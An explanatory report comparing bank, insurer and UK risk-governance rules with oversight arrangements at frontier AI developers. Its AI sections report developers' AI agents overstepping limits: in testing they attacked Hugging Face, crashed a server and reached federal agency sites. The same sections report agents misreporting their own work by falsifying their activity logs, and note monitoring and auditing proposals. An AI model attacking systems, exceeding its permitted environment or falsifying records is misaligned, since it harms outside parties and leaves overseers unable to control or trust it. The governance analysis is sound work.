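Supervisors also vet people who buy into an existing bank. In the United States, someone who wants 10 percent or more of a listed bank's voting shares generally has to notify regulators, who can object to the buyer's finances, competence or integrity. A company that acquires control becomes a bank holding company, which the Federal Reserve supervises. Vetting is less useful against a founder who was approved when the bank was small and became reckless after it grew.

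A growth limit puts pressure on a controlling owner that a risk committee cannot. The loss from Wells Fargo's limit was spread across thousands of shareholders, whereas a founder who held most of a bank's shares would bear most of the loss. A growth limit also restricts the damage while the dispute with the owner continues. But N26's second round of problems suggests that a supervisor should check more than the original fault before lifting a limit.

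A controller can also influence what the board and the CRO report. An appointed monitor solves this problem because it answers to the supervisor, and it can see whether the bank has made the repairs it promised. At N26, the monitors reported on progress, but replacing managers was up to others.

BaFin can go further. In June 2026 it suspended the powers of all three managers of Berenberg, a private bank in Hamburg, and put two special representatives in charge. According to the bank, auditors had found transactions whose purpose was unclear and had not received enough help to explain them. Deutschlandfunk's *BaFin entmachtet Berenberg-Bank-Leitung wegen möglicher Verstöße* (2026) calls this the toughest action BaFin can take over a bank's personnel. The measure works quickly, but the owners keep their shares, and a controlling owner could later appoint like-minded successors.

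To prevent that, supervisors need power over the votes. EU countries must let their supervisors act against owners who endanger a bank's sound management, including by suspending those owners' voting rights. American regulators can ban a controlling shareholder from banking, which also stops that person from voting for a bank's directors. To impose a ban, they must prove misconduct, and also dishonesty or serious disregard for the bank's safety. The case can take years, as it did with the Wells Fargo risk officer. Regulators may never be able to ban an honest founder with a dangerous strategy, so they will usually have to rely on capital requirements and limits on growth to restrain one.

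## Named risk officers in insurance and investment firms

The European Union's insurance law and a UK regime for most financial firms are meant to keep unsuitable people out of important posts, instead of relying only on bans after misconduct. Both specify posts, such as head of risk, that a firm must fill with an identified, suitable person. The firm must tell its supervisor about each appointment or, for the most senior posts in the UK, get approval beforehand.

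### Four control functions at EU insurers

The EU's Solvency II Directive, which took effect in January 2016, requires insurers to have four control functions. Risk management, compliance and internal audit do much the same jobs as in a bank. The actuarial function, which has no counterpart in the bank rules, oversees the estimate of what the insurer will have to pay in future claims. If the chief executive of a home insurer wants to grow by selling cheap flood cover, for example, the premiums arrive at once but a serious flood may be years away, so the profits depend on that estimate. At least once a year, the actuarial function must give the board a written report on how reliable the estimate is, with an opinion on which risks the insurer accepts. The board therefore hears from an expert other than the head of risk, even if the chief executive doesn't want the subject raised.

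Article 42 of the directive requires an insurer's top managers, and anyone who holds a key function, to have enough knowledge and experience to support sound management ("fit") and to be of good repute and integrity ("proper"). In Germany, BaFin extends the qualification test to the staff who work in these functions. The text published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, requires the insurer to notify its supervisor when the head of a key function changes. The directive does not require the supervisor's approval before the person starts, although some countries require it.

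A more detailed EU regulation protects the functions' independence. Each function must be free from influences that could stop it from working objectively, have unrestricted access to the information it needs, and report serious problems to the board promptly. A similar reporting duty would have given Credit Suisse's credit risk staff a reason to tell the board about Archegos's breaches of its risk limits in 2020, if they thought them serious enough. Solvency II does not require a risk committee, so the head of risk may report to the whole board.

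The directive is weaker on dismissals. An insurer must tell its supervisor if it replaced a key function holder because the person was no longer fit or proper. But if it dismisses its head of risk for opposing the flood policies, it need only report the successor's name. A recent review of the directive should close this gap. Insurers will have to give their supervisor the reasons for replacing any key function holder, according to Deloitte's *Solvency II Review 2025*. An insurer could still give a misleading reason, but the supervisor could ask the former head of risk for their account.

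EU countries have until January 29, 2027, to write the changes into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The changes will relax the governance rules for small insurers with simple businesses, as Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* explains. These insurers will be able to give one person several key functions, but the person responsible for internal audit will not be able to hold another key function.

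### Investment firms

Investment firms trade securities, manage clients' money or give advice. Most hold no deposits, so their failure is less likely to set off a run, and the EU regulates them less strictly than banks. Under its Investment Firms Directive, a firm needs a risk committee only if its on- and off-balance-sheet assets averaged more than €100 million over the previous four years. All the members must be non-executive directors who understand the firm's risk strategy. The UK has a similar rule but requires only half the members to be non-executives.

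Very large firms that trade for their own profit follow the bank rules instead. MF Global had about $41 billion in assets when it failed, so a European firm of its size and type would have needed a bank-style risk committee and an independent head of risk.

The detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, require an independent risk function where this is "appropriate and proportionate" to the firm's business. A small advisory firm can do without one if it can show that its risk procedures work. The rules also require the board to appoint and replace the compliance officer, but they do not give the head of risk the same protection. The head of risk seems to need it more, because they are more likely than a compliance officer to oppose a trade that is legal and profitable.

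### Approval and personal liability in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of a parliamentary commission's complaint in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The FCA oversees how all firms treat customers and behave in markets, and is the only regulator for most investment firms.

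The posts that need approval include the CRO and the chair of the risk committee (PRA, 2026). Before applying, the firm must check that the candidate is suitable, partly by getting references covering the previous six years. The regulators then review the application and may interview the candidate.

Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities, which makes it harder to claim later that a problem was someone else's job. At a bank, one senior manager, usually the chair of the risk committee, must be responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. A chair with this duty has a personal reason to resist if the chief executive tries to cut the CRO's staff.

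Under the regime's Duty of Responsibility, the regulators can fine or ban a senior manager if they can prove that the firm broke a rule in an area the manager was responsible for and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Suppose a bank's property lending breaks a regulatory requirement for a year, and the CRO's statement covers the monitoring of that lending. The CRO would probably have a good defence if they had warned the chief executive in writing and then gone to the risk committee, but might not if they had mentioned the problem only in a long quarterly report. The duty therefore gives CROs a reason to object early, though it may also encourage them to write memos mainly to protect themselves.

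Many investment firms have no approved CRO. Among firms that only the FCA regulates, the chief risk function exists only at "enhanced" ones, such as asset managers with at least £65 billion under management.

### Comparison with the American bank rule

| | EU insurers | UK regime | US bank holding companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the head of risk | The insurer, which notifies its supervisor | The firm, then the regulators before the person starts | The company, with examiners able to object later |
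| Who hears of a dismissal | The supervisor, with reasons from 2027 | The regulators, with reasons | Nobody outside the company, under Regulation YY |
| Who is personally liable | Depends on national law | A senior manager who did not take reasonable steps | A person whose own misconduct regulators can prove |

American regulators can also penalize individuals, as the Wells Fargo cases showed, but Regulation YY does not specify in advance what a CRO will have to answer for. It requires the CRO to have relevant experience and leaves the bank to judge whether a candidate has enough. Silicon Valley Bank and its supervisors decided only after its CRO was in the job that she lacked the experience for a bank of its size. Prior approval might not have prevented this, because the bank had grown so quickly, but a UK bank would have needed approval for whoever took over her work.

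A regulator that has to approve a new CRO can also ask why the last one left, which would have been useful when MF Global replaced Michael Roseman.

### What the 2020 evaluation found

Regulators rely heavily on the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) to argue that the regime works. The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and about 95 percent of the firms and senior managers that replied thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In a separate survey, around 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

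The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious about surveying the firms it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the surveyed firms were less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 that the PRA oversees. Who answered is a bigger problem than the sample's size, because a well-chosen sample of that size can represent all the firms. The people who answered for the firms had worked on putting the regime into practice, and the senior managers had needed the regulators' approval to get their posts. Firms cited better handovers between senior staff, clearer board responsibilities and more ethics training as improvements. These could all be useful, but none involved an executive dropping a dangerous plan.

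A survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more independent. Employees see how their bosses behave and have less reason to please the PRA. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But the group surveyed widened over those years, and confidence in banks' leaders may have been recovering anyway.

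The PRA assessed the regime using surveys, interviews and its own records. A better test would have been to compare changes at banks, which joined in 2016, with changes at asset managers, which joined almost four years later. Economists used a similar method to study the Dodd-Frank mandate.

Those records suggest that the regime changed how supervisors work. After important meetings with a firm, the PRA increasingly asked it to name the senior manager responsible for fixing each major risk. This may be the most practical benefit of naming people, because a supervisor can ask one person why a bank still has not repaired its liquidity test. The evidence on pay is less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut somebody's bonus, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

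### Few penalties and few reports

Public penalties have been rare. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and 16 were still open at the end of that period. Most of the completed cases involved conduct from before the regime. By May 2026 the regulators had brought no cases under the Duty of Responsibility, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech* (2026).

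UK regulators have used the regime's separate conduct rules to fine senior managers who were not risk officers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, about £82,000 for not properly overseeing a supplier before a disastrous computer migration.

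Cases may be rare because senior managers who fear a ban fix problems before they become breaches, much like the trader in Landier and colleagues' model. Cases could also be rare because regulators find it too hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. The low number of penalties is consistent with either explanation.

Firms' reports could help, because firms must tell the regulators when they discipline somebody for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 of the 7,850 or so approved posts that senior managers held. It received another 104 about more junior risk-takers.

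These totals look low beside the nearly 400 incidents that led to bonus cuts. The gap does not prove that firms held back reports, because the two figures cover different periods and a manager can lose a bonus over a bad result without breaking a conduct rule. But firms have reasons to let an executive resign quietly, and the PRA called the number of reports modest. The regime therefore gets much of its information from firms that may be embarrassed to provide it.

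### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and the two regulators set out to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of the regime's legal requirements created paperwork without improving governance or conduct. The first changes took effect in April 2026. Firms now have up to six months to report changes to a statement of responsibilities, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They also have 12 weeks to apply for approval of someone covering a vacant post, and that person can then stay until the regulators decide. Previously, firms had to obtain approval within the 12 weeks.

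The larger changes need a new law. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows the bill still before the House of Commons in late November. On October 22 the regulators proposed how they would use it, and they hope to put the changes into effect in the second half of 2027. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

- CROs, chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs would still need approval in advance.
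- At banks, insurers and the larger investment firms, chairs of risk committees and heads of internal audit would not. The firm would check them and notify the regulators, who could still insist on approval in exceptional cases.
- Firms would no longer have to certify every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit and proper.
- Firms would keep statements of responsibilities up to date but send them to the regulators only on request.
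- Firms would have 18 weeks instead of 12 to apply for approval of a temporary stand-in.
- The threshold for an "enhanced" asset manager would rise from £65 billion to £100 billion.

Under the last change, an asset manager with £80 billion would no longer need approval for its CRO unless the CRO also sat on its board.

The treatment of risk committee chairs is more troubling. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports some lawyers' warning that notification could let in "bad apples". Although the PRA had never formally rejected anyone by late 2020, as reformers can point out, firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, compared with 1,146 that the PRA approved. Some probably withdrew because they expected a refusal. Under the new system, the regulators would have to remove an unsuitable chair who had already started work. Until they did,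 a CRO in a dispute with the chief executive might have to take it to a chair who was the chief executive's friend.

Keeping approval for these chairs would probably cost little, since each firm has only one. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA puts the regime's annual cost at £434.5 million and expects to cut it by about 53 percent. That would save roughly £230 million, £133 million of it from ending the yearly certificates. Delay is also a weak objection, because the PRA already decides 98 percent of applications within two months, according to the FCA (2026).

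## Risk oversight at frontier AI developers today

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier AI developer to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer. The leading developers have set up their own oversight arrangements, in OpenAI's case partly under pressure from state officials. These arrangements mainly cover risks to outsiders, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or breaking into another company's computers.

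### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) still controls the company that builds and sells the models. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. Chief executive Sam Altman had sat on the earlier version. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members in 2024 were a technology founder, a retired general and a former Sony executive, according to The Decoder. Kolter therefore knows the technology, whereas nobody on JPMorgan's risk committee in 2012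 had run risk management at a bank.

The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these conditions:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
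- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives what its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
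- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. On paper they go further than Regulation YY, which does not expressly let a risk committee stop a transaction and does not require its members to put the public ahead of shareholders. However, OpenAI's mission is broad enough that a director who believes the company is more careful than its rivals could argue that a quick release serves humanity.

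The company's own board must also have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. The memorandum does not explain how the two committees should divide their work.

Below the board, OpenAI's arrangement looks less like a bank's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leaders approve or reject them, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The chief executive appoints the group's members. No single executive has a chief risk officer's job. OpenAI has had a head of preparedness, but the Financial Times reported that it disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

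### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified about the committee's work in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times. He also reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

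Few of the bank studies found anything as direct as a committee delaying a product. But this account of delays comes from the committee's own chair, in a case against his organization, and it omits which models were delayed, for how long and what changed as a result. The interviews with bank committee chairs had the same weakness.

OpenAI's most serious known incident happened during testing, before there was any release to delay. In July 2026, about 700 of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

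The committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. At Credit Suisse, staff discussed the warnings about Archegos for months without telling the directors.

Part-time directors need help to find out what is happening in a large research company. The critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although OpenAI may have assigned staff without announcing it. They also noted that by September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had until late October to have a second such director.

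On November 16, California's attorney general sued both the nonprofit and the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that it appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

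### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic has a named officer instead of a specialist board committee. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, creates a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees how the company carries out the policy and reports serious breaches to the board. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board.

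This arrangement gives the officer more formal power over a release than a CRO has under any of the bank rules, but less independence. When Jared Kaplan took the post in October 2024, he was already a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Under the Basel principles, a CRO should not have this kind of double role.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. This makes it harder for investors or founders to replace a board that opposes them. However, the trust does not approve models, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

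In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell short of the required standard. The new version drops that commitment where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. The company now sets safety goals in a published roadmap and issues regular risk reports, some of which get outside review. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In Bouvard and Lee's model, competing trading firms face the same pressure.

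The change also shows that a company's own limit offers little protection once the company no longer wants it. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, which is clearer than anything in Regulation YY about raising a limit, but Anthropic still dropped its commitment to pause.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

All five developers have published policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI say much less about who enforces the thresholds.

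Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers decisions to internal councils of managers and experts. Its parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to create a board committee for risk and compliance, but did so to settle a shareholder lawsuit about competition law. Meta's board has an Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, but the company's 2025 framework leaves decisions on models to senior managers. xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, says in its framework that it has designated "risk owners" for particular dangers, but does not name the owners or say which directors they answer to.

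Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. An independent committee at either company would therefore have the same weakness as one at a bank with a controlling shareholder.

The table shows what the companies have published about oversight of their models, leaving aside their pledges under the White House accord.

| Developer | Board committee | Named risk officer | Reporting line | Internal audit of model safety | Outside check |
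|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | None with a CRO's role | Advisory group to senior leaders, overseen by the committee | None described | Four embedded assessors, and meetings with California's attorney general |
| Anthropic | None specific to model risk | Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive and informs the board | None described | Review of some risk reports |
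| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's general committees | None | Internal councils | None described | Outside tests of some models |
| Meta | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, with a general remit | None | Senior managers | None described | No standing arrangement described |
| xAI | None described | Unnamed "risk owners" | None described | None described | No standing arrangement described |

### The EU code of practice

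The closest counterpart to the banks' three lines is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

The chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can satisfy this part of the code in the following way:

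- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run research or products, since their work creates the risk.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who checks whether the rest is working.

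The code also calls on companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It does not specify who must approve the dismissal of the executive responsible for monitoring, whereas the OCC's guidelines and the EU's own banking directive specify this for a bank's head of risk.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the EU code and California's law. The framework gives oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, but does not say who holds the other three responsibilities. The document is a public summary, so the full version may say more. It's hard to see how an Irish subsidiary's directors could stop a training run in California without the parent company's agreement. The framework does send material changes to both the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board.

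### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the form of oversight to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for making sure it follows its own procedures. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The developer must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Like a CRO's quarterly report, these reports give directors a source of information besides the chief executive.

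A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's two frameworks and found that the one written for regulators is weaker. The older *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The older policy still applies, but it dates from April 2025 and does not reflect the committee's new position or powers. OpenAI began rewriting it after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

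New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a similar framework. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience judging whether a risk function works. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it would support annual independent audits in California too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

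### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) sets out four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and will empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

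For Meta and xAI, the pledge to have a board committee goes well beyond anything in their published frameworks. It also gives directors reports from outside the company, which Regulation YY does not. But the clauses do not define independence, set how often the committee should meet, give it power to stop a release, or mention a chief risk officer.

The accord is voluntary and does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will write the standards themselves at regular meetings. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide with its rivals much of what the auditor looks for.

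The clearest step since then came from OpenAI on November 16, the day California sued it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

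OpenAI linked this work to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors can see source code, training data and unreleased models, so their access is closer to a bank examiner's than to an ordinary product tester's. Unlike examiners, they have this access by agreement with OpenAI and cannot order it to correct anything.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

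On September 28, the day before the accord, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and telling users what it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and those qualities, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

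OpenAI's own safety tests therefore led it to give up a product it had been about to sell. That counts as restraint, though the company also had commercial reasons to be careful. A model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and OpenAI had admitted days earlier that its models had accessed two federal agencies' websites during testing.

OpenAI has not said who made the decision to scrap Astra 6.1. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group normally makes a recommendation, senior leaders decide and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the same bodies but says only that the advisory group "may" review such decisions. Jain's statement does not mention the board committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that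 a private company should not be the one to make it.

The committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. If executives acted on their own, the case resembles Goldman Sachs' decision to cut its subprime exposure, which executives also made without a board committee. The California memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in the first report when the committee has delayed or halted a model.

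## Whether the bank rules could be applied to frontier AI developers

The idea of running an AI company's safety work like a bank's risk function predates most of the arrangements developers have today. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sorts a developer's staff into the three lines that banks use. Research and product managers form the first line, a risk team under a CRO forms the second with help from lawyers and compliance staff, and internal auditors form the third. The reporting lines are also the same as a bank's.

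Schuett expected much of the benefit to come from finding safety practices that look good on paper but fail in practice. For example, a developer might require researchers to assess the dangers of every large project, and the researchers might learn to split projects into pieces too small to need an assessment. Nobody on the project would have a reason to report this, but an auditor who compared the assessments with the finished models would notice. Schuett also admitted that he could find no high-quality study showing that the three lines reduce risk in any industry.

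In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for internal auditors but concedes that they slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognize a practice that doesn't work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions, such as how much technical information auditors should see and how often they should audit.

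Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts in spring 2023 whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty-one replied, about half of them from AI companies. Of the 37 who answered the question on a board risk committee, 81 percent agreed that companies should have one. Agreement was 79 percent among the 38 who answered on a CRO and 86 percent among the 51 who answered on internal audit.

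The average share for all 50 statements was 85 percent, so the committee and the CRO were slightly less popular than the typical proposal. Testing models for dangerous capabilities got 98 percent. The company employees rated internal audit lower than academics did (1.12 against 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2), though with so few people the gap could be chance. The experts rated one-sentence descriptions and were not asked whether the committee should be able to stop a release.

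Most developers did not follow the advice about a CRO. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic scored well, with 75 percent.

### Regulation YY rewritten for an AI developer

Much of the Federal Reserve's rule would need only small changes to apply to frontier AI developers. The table covers its main clauses and adds a clause on dismissal, which the rule lacks.

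| Regulation YY | Version for an AI developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets | Covers companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power | Needs a substitute |
| Committee approves risk-management policies | Committee approves danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, and any change that weakens them | Carries over |
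| Committee deals only with risk, meets quarterly and keeps minutes | The same, plus a meeting before each of the largest training runs and releases | Carries over, with an addition |
| Independent director chairs the committee | The same, but working for a major investor or supplier also counts as a tie | Carries over, with an addition |
| One member has managed risk at a large financial firm | One member has managed safety in a hazardous industry or tested advanced AI models | Needs a substitute |
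| CRO oversees risk limits and monitors compliance | Officer oversees limits on what models may do and where they may run | Needs a substitute |
| CRO reports to the committee and the chief executive, at least quarterly to the committee | The same, plus a report within a day of any serious breach | Carries over, with an addition |
| CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | The same, with no bonus for releasing a model on time | Carries over |
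| Board of a company with at least $100 billion in assets sets how much liquidity risk it may take | None | No counterpart |
| No clause on dismissing the CRO | Committee approves the dismissal, and the company publishes its reasons | Borrowed from the OCC guidelines and the Basel principles |

Assets are a poor test of who should follow the rule, because a small company with rented computers could train a dangerous model. California's SB 53 covers developers based on the computing power they use to train a model, and reserves its heaviest duties for those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But thresholds based on computing power go out of date, because better methods let developers train dangerous models with less of it.

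Quarterly meetings suit bank lending better than AI training, so the table adds meetings before particular decisions. The committee should probably also approve the first use of a powerful new model inside the company, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. In the 2023 survey, 78 percent of the 36 people who answered agreed that companies should treat internal use much like a public release.

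A risk officer's report at an AI developer would look quite different from one at a bank. A bank's CRO can write that loans secured on shops have reached 94 percent of their limit. The AI developer's officer might report that staff ran 400 tests without monitoring last month, that AI agents left their permitted environment twice, and that two of the nine safety tests for the next model remain unfinished.

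### What banks have and AI developers lack

A bank's limits are mostly in dollars, but managers can still change how they estimate a risk instead of reducing it, as Silicon Valley Bank did. An AI developer's most important limits are matters of judgment, such as whether a model gives an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. The answer depends partly on how hard the testers try, so executives can deny that the company has crossed a threshold.

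Some limits can be much simpler, such as a rule that no agent may reach the internet during a test. This rule is easy to check, provided the agent does not keep the records itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July, and proposes that a separate system always write the logs.

AI developers also have no agreed equivalent of bank capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that they could borrow the structure of the post-2008 rules, including buffers and stress tests, and proposes a way to set buffers for risks that build up inside several companies at once. The proposal still needs to be tested. Unlike bank capital, a safety margin in a test does not make shareholders pay for losses, so it does not change which risks they want the company to take.

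Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $2 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But if courts would make the developer pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $0.5 billion, and a risk committee loyal to shareholders should approve the release. Full liability, backed by compulsory insurance, would bring the committee's interests closer to the public's, although no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

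At a bank, a CRO who protects the bank's money also protects its depositors much of the time. Lenders may also notice trouble and withdraw their money or charge more. The people harmed by an AI developer's model are often strangers who have no contract with the developer and get no warning. Wells Fargo's false accounts similarly harmed customers while barely affecting the bank's results, which is partly why managers overlooked them.

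Directors would be hard to find. Banks can recruit retired bankers and former supervisors, but frontier AI companies are too young to have many retired executives. Schuett assumed that companies would struggle to hire people who knew both AI and risk management, and would have to train AI experts in risk management or risk experts in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that qualified people have often worked for a developer or will later, and want a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer they have overseen. Former employees may also own shares in the company they left.

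A risk committee's independence would depend on who controls the company, as it does at a bank, so it would be weakest at Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, may test its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because outside shareholders will now see the share price fall whenever a safety decision delays a product.

Speed is the most obvious difference from banking, though it is easily exaggerated. No committee could have met in time to stop agents that attacked a company over two and a half days. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May and understood what it meant only after an audit in July. A report to directors in June might have shortened that delay. For incidents too fast for a meeting, the committee has to decide in advance what will trigger an automatic shutdown.

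They also want each developer to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a model takes five months to build and seven to check, unanswered questions will pile up unless the developer waits. The developer would therefore also commit in advance to which checks it must finish before the next step.

### Embedded evaluators in place of examiners

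In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The closest model is the examiner who works full time inside a large bank. Anthropic makes this comparison too, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

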